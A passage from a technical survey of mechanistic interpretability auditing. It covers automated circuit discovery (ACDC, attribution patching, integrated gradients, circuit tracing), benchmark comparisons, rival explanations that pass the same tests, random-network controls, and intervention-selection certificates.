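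Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can find a false algorithm. They imagine adding a unit to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing. Suppose the unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a direction the model does use is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. After "The man next to the counter", the state is (−3, −1) and the model writes "is". The same sentence about a woman gives (3, −1). If the auditor copies the component of that second state along the direction halfway between these two into the first, the state becomes (0, 2) and the model writes "are". Gender then seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses it that way.

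This resembles the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found, but those worked by activating a dormant direction. Here the model uses the second direction in ordinary sentences, so a check for dormant directions would miss the problem. Real models can have similar pairs of directions without anyone adding a unit. Sutter and colleagues (2026) report finding false features of this kind in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that predicting the effects of interventions is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

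An auditor could reject the claim about gender without any swaps, because the unaltered model writes "is" after both subjects. The risk of accepting a false algorithm is greater when it gives the right answer on every ordinary input. For example, adding the first two numbers first always gives the same total as adding the last two first, so an auditor can tell these algorithms apart only by using swaps.

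## Finding circuits automatically

An auditor can test an algorithm only if someone has thought of it. If nobody has, software can search the network for a circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Because the residual stream is a sum, the software can replace what one component sends to one later component without changing the other connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 Small.

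### Deleting connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a routine that researchers had been following by hand. They chose a behaviour, some prompts and a measure of success, decided which units of the network to study, and then patched repeatedly until they had stripped away everything unnecessary. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching:

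1. Run the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Start at the network's output and take the connections into it one at a time. Give each connection the value it had on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the network's predictions barely change, delete the connection, which means leaving the corrupted value in place for good. Otherwise restore the original value.
4. Move back to the next component and repeat until the search reaches the input.

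The researcher sets a threshold, τ, that defines "barely". ACDC deletes a connection if

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full network and H is what remains of it so far. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose D is 0.100 and the threshold τ is 0.01. If corrupting a connection raises D to 0.104, ACDC deletes it because the increase is less than τ. If corrupting the next one raises D to 0.150, ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise D but not the total increase, so 100 deletions that each raise D by 0.004 would raise it by 0.4.

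In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC is not robust. On two tiny networks built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it replaced connections' values with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

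In another case, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the connections. This can happen when either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, because ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other.

The published ACDC algorithm also needs a separate run over the prompts for every connection, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) states that it grows exponentially, which seems too pessimistic. Even with quadratic growth, ACDC takes too much compute to use on large models.

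### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the change in the output measure per unit of a very small change in an activation. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activations together. The estimated effect of corrupting a connection is then

(corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

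If the value would rise from 2 to 5 and the logit difference falls by 0.4 per unit, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The whole calculation takes one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. The software then ranks the connections and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher wants.

Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its estimates of individual patching effects were poor. On a task about completing a computer program's documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice their size. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that human-found circuits are also an imperfect standard. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

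Attribution patching's estimates can fail because a gradient describes only what happens close to the clean value. Suppose a component passes on its input up to a maximum of 1, and its input is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the component is saturated at an input of 2, so a small change there doesn't affect the output. The gradient is 0, so attribution patching estimates that corrupting the input has no effect.

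Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs:

score = (corrupted value − clean value) × average gradient over m blends

They use five blends. In the example, the component's inputs are then 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true −1. Researchers can also use the KL divergence as the measure with this method. That doesn't work with ordinary attribution patching, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 in the clean run, so every gradient there is 0.

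The improvement was large on some tasks, such as one that required GPT-2 Small to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. On that task, circuits from ordinary attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they included many heads that received no input. Integrated gradients avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input words to the first MLP. But on sentences like the one about Mary and John, circuits from both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while those from exact patching recovered over 80%.

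AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word hardly responds to a small change. The remedy is to recompute the attention exactly and use gradients only for the steps after it. The second is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 2.0 along one path and lowers it by 1.5 along another, its true effect is 0.5, but an estimate that puts the decrease at 2.0 would give a total of 0. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient calculation makes this cancellation less likely. The paper also suggests patching random groups of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how much the search could have missed.

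### Graphs built from learned features

A list of heads and MLPs is often hard to interpret because each one plays many unrelated roles. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead build their graphs from learned features. They train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then substitute this network for the MLPs to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right without being very confident.

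That is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues make a local version that copies the original model's attention patterns and adds error terms, which are the parts of each MLP's output that the features don't reproduce. If an MLP outputs 5 and the features account for 4, the error term is 1.

The local version now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because it is built to. The match would be just as exact if the features accounted for 1 and left an error of 4.

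The attribution graph has arrows from the input words, features and error terms to later features and the answer. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a large one marks a gap in the explanation.

Software then prunes the graph, by default removing about 90% of the nodes and reducing the behaviour it explains by about 20%. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people label the features and group similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

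The local version may still use different mechanisms from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by intervening on the original. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. When they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2 and would suggest 92. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not always its new value.

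Both these tests and the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so neither can reveal a feature that works by changing which words the model attends to. In another example, the model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "NDAG" after being given the "N". The word "National" had little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention. For each intervention in that example, they chose the range of layers that most reduced the score of the right answer, so the reported effects are probably larger than typical ones.

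If a model has public weights and someone has trained transcoders for it, outsiders can make similar graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a software library introduced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

### How the search methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions and sentences about names. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. The benchmark corrupts everything outside each circuit and uses the logit difference to calculate f, the same recovery score as in activation patching. The score is 0 when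 every connection is corrupted and 1 when the circuit behaves like the full network.

The benchmark summarises f by its average over all sizes and its average distance from 1. If f were 1.3 at every size, the average would be 1.3 and the distance 0.3. A circuit that leaves out parts that work against the right answer scores better on the average but worse on the distance.

The choice of summary matters a lot. On the names task with Google's Gemma-2 2B, integrated gradients scored an average of 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full network did. The same method also scored an average distance from 1 of 0.04. The two results must come from different circuits, because values that average 3.20 can't be within 0.04 of 1 on average.

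Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a later competition that used the benchmark. The last three rows of this table come from that competition. The first three columns of figures give the distance, so 0 is best. The final column shows how well each method recovered a circuit that Mueller and colleagues had trained into a model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

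| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
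| Training a mask that switches connections off | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Combining four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Keeping connections with stable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average across the tasks and both summaries. Surprisingly, exact patching often did worse than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain some of the difference. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, so it can miss the effects of corrupting many connections together.

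The competition entries improved on several of these results, but Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the summary. They did not compare running times, and many entries covered only some of the models.

Small differences in the table are hard to interpret. The distance gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections count for only a tenth of the score. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 2% and worked perfectly at 5% and above would still score about 0.03. Yet people can hope to read only the small circuits, and Hanna and colleagues aim for 1% to 2% of the connections.

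To test a single circuit, an auditor can compare it with many random circuits of the same size. If 20 out of 1,000 random circuits did as well, a random circuit would do this well about 2% of the time. Beating random circuits is easy, because those in the benchmark scored about as they would if they failed at every size up to half the network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied its stricter tests for preservation, confinement and unnecessary parts to six published circuits. The circuits that people had built into a model came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

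### Circuits that change with the data

The circuit a search finds can also depend on which prompts it uses. One team in the competition found that a connection might appear to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another from the same task. The team therefore recalculated the scores on many resampled sets of prompts and kept only connections that consistently helped or consistently hurt.

The entry with the strongest results on distance used this filter. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, its distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. The task had only 110 training questions, but the same entry did well on it with two other models, so the small sample can't fully explain the poor result.

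When an auditor finds different circuits in two samples, it is better to run each circuit on the other sample's prompts and see whether it still works than to count the components the circuits share. Hanna and colleagues show that the count can mislead. They compared a circuit for completing "Tirana, the capital of" with one for completing "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". Of all the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped.

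The replacement values also affect the results. On the names task with GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 with values from contrasting sentences and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself corrupts connections with values from contrasting sentences. So the result doesn't show that averages would be worse under every test.

### Discovering the variables

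Locating a circuit doesn't reveal which concepts its components handle. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate features without labels, but in the benchmark's tests of causal variables, Mueller and colleagues found these features no better than the network's own units. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2 2B, the IIA for the answer variable, averaged over layers, was 73% for autoencoder features, 84% for individual units and 95% for distributed alignment search. All three methods, including the autoencoders, still used an expert's causal model to choose or train the features.

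In the competition, one team added non-linear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on untrained networks.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, try to find the variables without naming them in advance. In their main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs yes for doctors and no for painters. For accountants and others in middle-income jobs, it outputs yes more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, one each for high earners, middle-income men, middle-income women and low earners.

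The software compresses the network's final activations into a few numbers that it can use to predict the class. Many combinations of gender and occupation predict the class equally well, so this step alone would not separate the two. The software therefore also looks for pairs of classes where changing only one number turns some example of one class into an example of the other.

For example, suppose we code women as 0, men as 1, and a middle-income occupation as 1. If the software stores gender and then occupation, middle-income women are (0, 1) and middle-income men are (1, 1), so only the first number differs. If it stored the sum and difference of occupation and gender instead, the groups would be (1, 1) and (2, 0). Both numbers would differ, so the training would penalise that encoding.

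Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale, under two assumptions. First, the log-probability of each class must be a weighted sum of the concepts, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Second, for every concept, there must be two classes that a change in that concept alone can separate.

In simulations designed to satisfy the second assumption, the method scored between 0.89 and 1 (where 1 is perfect) for keeping two or three concepts separate. Similar methods without the constraint scored at most 0.54. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to a model's refusals of harmful requests, but they accept that nobody can verify the second assumption in that case.

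The training uses recorded activations and class labels and does not intervene on the network, so the claim that the concepts are causal depends on those assumptions. Someone also has to choose how many concepts to use, interpret them, and either define the classes or have software cluster the model's outputs.

### What a person still chooses

Automatic searches leave several decisions to the researcher, and each one can change the circuit:

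| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | A vague behaviour may produce a mixture of several circuits. |
| The contrasting prompts | If the corrupted sentence contains a random new name, the task becomes preferring the right name to that random one. |
| The measure | ACDC recovered the circuit for the names task less well with the logit difference than with the KL divergence. |
| The units | A graph of heads can't show differences between neurons, or between word positions unless it lists them separately. |
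| The threshold or size | The benchmark avoids this choice by averaging over sizes, but an auditor has to report a particular circuit. |
| The meaning of each component | In the acronym example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered. |

### Agents that propose explanations

Researchers have begun to give the last of these jobs to AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, a system that gives an agent a circuit and examples of its inputs and outputs. The agent observes the components, proposes a role for each, tests its proposals and revises them. It might conclude that an MLP marks certain inputs and a later head combines the marks. It must also describe what the whole circuit does. The agents produced useful explanations, but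 no underlying language model was consistently the best.

These tests need unfamiliar circuits. An agent asked about the circuit for Mary and John could repeat the roles researchers have published without learning anything from its experiments. Even a correct explanation would not show that the agent could explain a new circuit.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also have agents search for the features. An agent writes sets of prompts, groups similar activations and picks out features that distinguish the sets. Another process proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart. For example, if a feature might respond either to French or to any mention of France, an English sentence about Paris would separate the two explanations. The resulting explanations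 were better than those a model wrote in a single attempt, both on Gemma-2 models and on specially trained networks with few connections.

Prompts of this kind show what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the output. An auditor would still need to change the feature inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes as the agent's explanation predicts.

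## When rival explanations pass the same tests

An explanation that correctly predicts the results of interventions may have rivals that predict them equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rivals in networks small enough for software to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

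The software first tested candidate circuits by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR without error. It found 85 circuits that did. It then looked for explanations of each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. On average, 536 different assignments fitted each circuit, making over 45,000 explanations in all.

Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways to compute XOR and searched for neurons that matched the steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

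They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The kind of simplification has to match because a detailed account and a summary of it can both be true.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. In networks with two neurons per hidden layer, the circuit search found a median of 38 explanations and the algorithm search found a median of 8. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit search also skipped the largest circuits, so its true counts are higher.

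### How much the rivals differ

Some of these rivals hardly disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every algorithm that fitted. Two of the four were:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Both algorithms use the same neurons for their intermediate steps and differ only in how they label them. The second changes "not both" to "both" and "at least one" to "neither". Copying a neuron's value from another run has the same effect whatever its label, so no swap could separate these two explanations, and an auditor has no reason to try. A more substantial disagreement was about location, since either of two neurons could serve as the step "A or B".

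Other rivals survived only because the search for logic gates relied on observation. In one circuit, a neuron receives a signal P, which is true unless both inputs are true, and a signal Q, which is true only when both inputs are false. One explanation is that the neuron computes "P or Q", and another is that it just copies P. These differ only when P is false and Q is true, which would require both inputs to be true and both to be false. No input can produce that state, but an auditor could create it by setting the two earlier neurons directly, and the result would rule out one of the explanations.

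It is also unusually easy to find many different explanations for XOR. It has four possible inputs, so a test of one variable involves only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. A harder task should rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained networks of the same size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, then levelled off at about four gates.

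They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several rivals may be equally small, and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

More recently, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reported tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Rival explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. An auditor who studies borderline decisions, such as close calls between two applicants, should therefore expect more rival explanations than one who studies clear rejections.

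### Explanations of random networks

A method may even find an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

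Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

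In the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random network as for the trained one, but the difference was larger in smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks therefore preserved some real information about the text, even though they had not learned it.

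The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. Those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that responds only to "doctor" is easy to describe, but the description shows nothing about how the model makes hiring decisions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculates

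p = (1 + random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + random copies tested)

If none of 20 random copies scores as high as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. The paper describes a test of BERT, an older language model, in which a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifier did on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still carries information about which words it received, and words such as "terrible" reveal a lot about sentiment.

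Sutter and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks showed why searches with flexible maps need a similar control. But this control is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. If a method scores higher on the trained network, training affected the score, but it could have raised the scores of several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These were not false alarms like the salmon result, because the networks did compute the gate.

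### When several explanations are harmless

One reply is that rival explanations do no harm if they make the same predictions about everything an auditor cares about. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues make this comparison, and they accept that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

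Some evidence from language models supports the reply. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a test in which varying seven analytic choices together produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, because changing more of the analysis can change what the search is looking for. But an auditor can't assume that rival explanations are harmless without testing whether one can replace another.

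Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They test whether two networks share an explanation without working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble those of the other network as closely as they resemble those of the original.

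They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. An auditor could use such a test to check whether an updated model still works the same way. The test would not reveal how the model works, and making the variants requires knowing which parts don't matter.

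Whether rival explanations agree also depends on which interventions one considers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that narrowing the set of interventions can't make an explanation unique, because it removes tests that might have separated the rivals. Considering fewer interventions can make the rivals agree, but only on a narrower set of questions.

### Choosing interventions on which candidates disagree

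In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) present Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), a method for checking that agreement. They tested it on networks that read images of three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. The pointer selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5, and 0 otherwise.

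The digits are also coloured on a scale from green (0) to red (1). In every image the auditor sees, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could get the answer right by using either shape or colour.

More images of this kind would not help. Suppose a shape reader and a colour reader agree on every ordinary image but disagree on 40% of possible edits. An auditor who reports "shape" is wrong about 40% of edits if the network reads colour, and the reverse is true of one who reports "colour". A compromise between the two could be wrong about 20% in both cases, but nothing can do better in the worst case. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove this in general:

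worst-case error ≥ ½ × the largest disagreement between candidates that fit the data

This limit applies to any auditor who only observes, however much data there is, if the revealing combinations never occur. If they do occur, observation may be enough. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of edits to a single digit. When one in ten training digits had a random colour, disagreement fell to 3%.

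ISS replaces passive observation with a loop:

1. List every candidate causal model that fits the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which at least two candidates disagree.
3. Apply it to the real network.
4. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat until no permitted intervention, up to a chosen cost, would make the remaining candidates disagree.

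For example, one image has a red 7 as the pointer and a red 9 on the right, and the network outputs 1. If the auditor recolours the 9 green, a network that reads shape should still output 1, while one that reads colour should output 0, so this single edit rules out one of the two explanations.

The loop can end with several candidates left, all making the same prediction for every permitted intervention. If the true model was on the original list, it is one of them, because it always predicts correctly and so is never discarded. The others therefore match the network on every permitted intervention too. The auditor can check the stopping rule by comparing the candidates alone, without knowing which one is true. Khanzadeh and colleagues call the result a certificate.

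### The results on coloured digits

The actual candidates in this experiment were more complex than "shape" or "colour". Each network had one internal unit per digit. The auditor knew how those units should combine to give the answer, but not how each unit responded to every combination of shape and colour. This left infinitely many candidates, so the software used exact optimisation methods instead of listing them. It treated two predictions as equal if they were within 0.05 of each other.

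Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each. Nine were trained normally, on data where colour matched size always, usually or half the time. Six used a known random mixture of shape and colour. The other three had a hidden bypass, described below.

A high score on ordinary images was no evidence that the intended explanation, that the networks read shape, was right. The networks trained on perfectly matched colours scored 100% on ordinary images, the highest of any group that fitted the candidates' assumptions, but the explanation mispredicted 32% of their responses to edits in the wider of two ranges.

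Across the 15 networks without a bypass, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify the narrower range, in which an edit could change a digit's colour by at most half the scale. The average was 7.6 for networks whose training colours always matched size and 21.1 for those whose colours matched size only half the time. ISS's interventions totalled 4.0 on a measure based mainly on how far they changed the colours. The total was 5.3 when interventions were picked at random from those on which candidates disagreed, and 33.9 when they were picked at random from all interventions. So most of the reduction came from restricting the choice to interventions on which candidates disagreed, rather than from finding the one with the lowest score among them.

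The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images. For those images, Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates from 1,728 runs against every permitted intervention, and all the certificates held. For the remaining 4%, where the observed data had misled the auditor about some digit, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

These results are strong, but the case was favourable because the auditor knew the main structure of the network and each concept had its own unit. In a language model, an auditor would first have to find where the concepts are stored, for instance with distributed alignment search, and a flexible enough map between concepts and activations could make a false algorithm appear to match the model. Each certificate also covers only one image, so an auditor would still need to sample images and report the uncertainty to make a claim about images in general.

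### What every candidate takes for granted

In the three bypass networks, the pointer's internal unit existed but did nothing. A separate part of the network read the pointer and selected the digit. Every candidate wrongly described the selection as going through the unit.

This mistake was harmless while the auditor could edit only the image, because the surviving candidates predicted the network's responses correctly and every certificate in the narrower range held. An auditor who wanted to know only how the network reacts to recoloured digits could have relied on them, but an engineer who tried to correct the network by adjusting the pointer's unit would have found that the adjustment had no effect.

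When the permitted interventions included setting that unit by hand, 97% of runs over the wider range ended with a void certificate. ISS tests only predictions on which the candidates differ, and all of them gave the same account of what the unit did. Skipping shared predictions made the loop efficient but also caused it to miss the error.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a separate round of random checks, which compare the survivors' shared predictions with the real network. Twenty such checks refuted 69% of the void certificates. The number of checks required depends on how often the survivors are wrong:

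checks = ln(1/β) / ρ

Here ρ is the share of interventions that the surviving explanations get wrong, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the problem. An auditor needs 60 checks to have a 95% chance of catching survivors that are wrong about 5% of interventions. Twenty checks would catch them about 64% of the time. Choosing interventions at random from the start, without looking for disagreements, exposed the problem in 97% of runs but takes much more work.

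Candidate explanations written by people carry the same risk. Suppose several experts disagree about how a hiring model combines an applicant's name with their career history, but all assume that it infers sex from the name. If it actually infers sex from the hobbies listed on the résumé, the experts could settle all their disagreements and still be wrong. Changing the name would expose the error, but ISS might never run that test if every expert predicted the same result.

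Candidate graphs generated by software can share a mistake too, because the same procedure produces them all. Agreement among many of them is weak evidence if none could have represented the true cause. The graphs that Valério et al. generated by resampling could vary a great deal and still all omit an applicant's unrecorded birthplace, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' medical graphs could not include writing style.

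ISS requires the candidates to include the true model, or one that makes the same predictions, but they don't have to be drawn by an expert. Combining graphs from experts and from several kinds of software makes it more likely that the list includes such a model, since their mistakes may differ. However, a longer list takes more interventions to narrow down. A list of every conceivable model would contain the right one, but the auditor would have to try every permitted intervention, because no result would rule out any possible outcome of the next intervention. The auditor therefore has to restrict the list, and the random checks test whether that restriction was a mistake. Finding interventions that separate the candidates can also be computationally hard.

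### Stating the claim and its assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to make such restrictions visible. Joshi and colleagues, in *Position*, want every claim about a network's internals to specify the estimand, the class of interventions it covers, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A researcher without a magnet should report only that sight and weight do not distinguish the filings.

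For the coloured digits, the estimand would be the network's output on a particular image after an edit. The intervention class would be recolourings and digit swaps up to a stated limit, and the equivalence class would be the surviving candidates. Stated this way, the claim about the bypass networks is true for edits to the image and clearly does not cover edits to the pointer's unit.

In their *Position*, Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule modelled on economics. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports the claim. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it showed that these assumptions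 hold.

None of the ten papers in the review had a section on identification assumptions, but six discussed some assumptions in the text. None included a test that could have refuted the causal claim, and three explored how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score as causal support without separately stating what had to be true for the score to support the claim, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how such scores can mislead. Only one person coded the papers, so nobody checked these judgements independently.

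They then extended the review to 30 papers, with two coders working only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any paper, and between 19 and 26 papers appeared to use a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But an abstract seldom shows whether a paper has a particular section, so the count could easily have been zero even if all 30 papers had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, yet they still describe the absence of such sections as a robust finding. The extension can show only that abstracts rarely disclose assumptions, and even on that question the coders agreed on just 57% of papers.

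Even without these counts, Méloux and colleagues' results show that thousands of explanations can get a perfect score, so a reader needs to know which of them the researchers considered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should report every explanation that passes, instead of an arbitrary one, along with comparisons against random networks. It acknowledges that researchers could still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, but others could see that choice.

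Disclosure has limits, because an auditor of a bypass network could state in good faith that the pointer's unit controls the selection, and the certificate would still be void. The statement would at least give others a specific claim to test by setting the unit and checking whether the output changes. Lin and Liu also concede that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and their templates for authors to copy may encourage this. Their most useful proposal is therefore to require authors to test an assumption or name a result that would refute it, since copying text can't supply the result of an experiment.

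## What limits audits of large models and long-running agents

Researchers developed most of the tests described so far on small networks, single sentences or short documents. An audit of a large model, or of an agent that works for days, faces four further limits: the computation a search takes, the human work of interpreting its results, how much behaviour those results cover, and the reliability of the AI agents that might do the work instead.

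### Circuit questions with no fast general method

GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form about 10¹⁸ different groups of 13. At a million groups a second, an auditor would need more than 30,000 years to test them all and find the best 13-head circuit. Searches such as ACDC finish sooner because they skip almost all the groups, so they can miss the best one.

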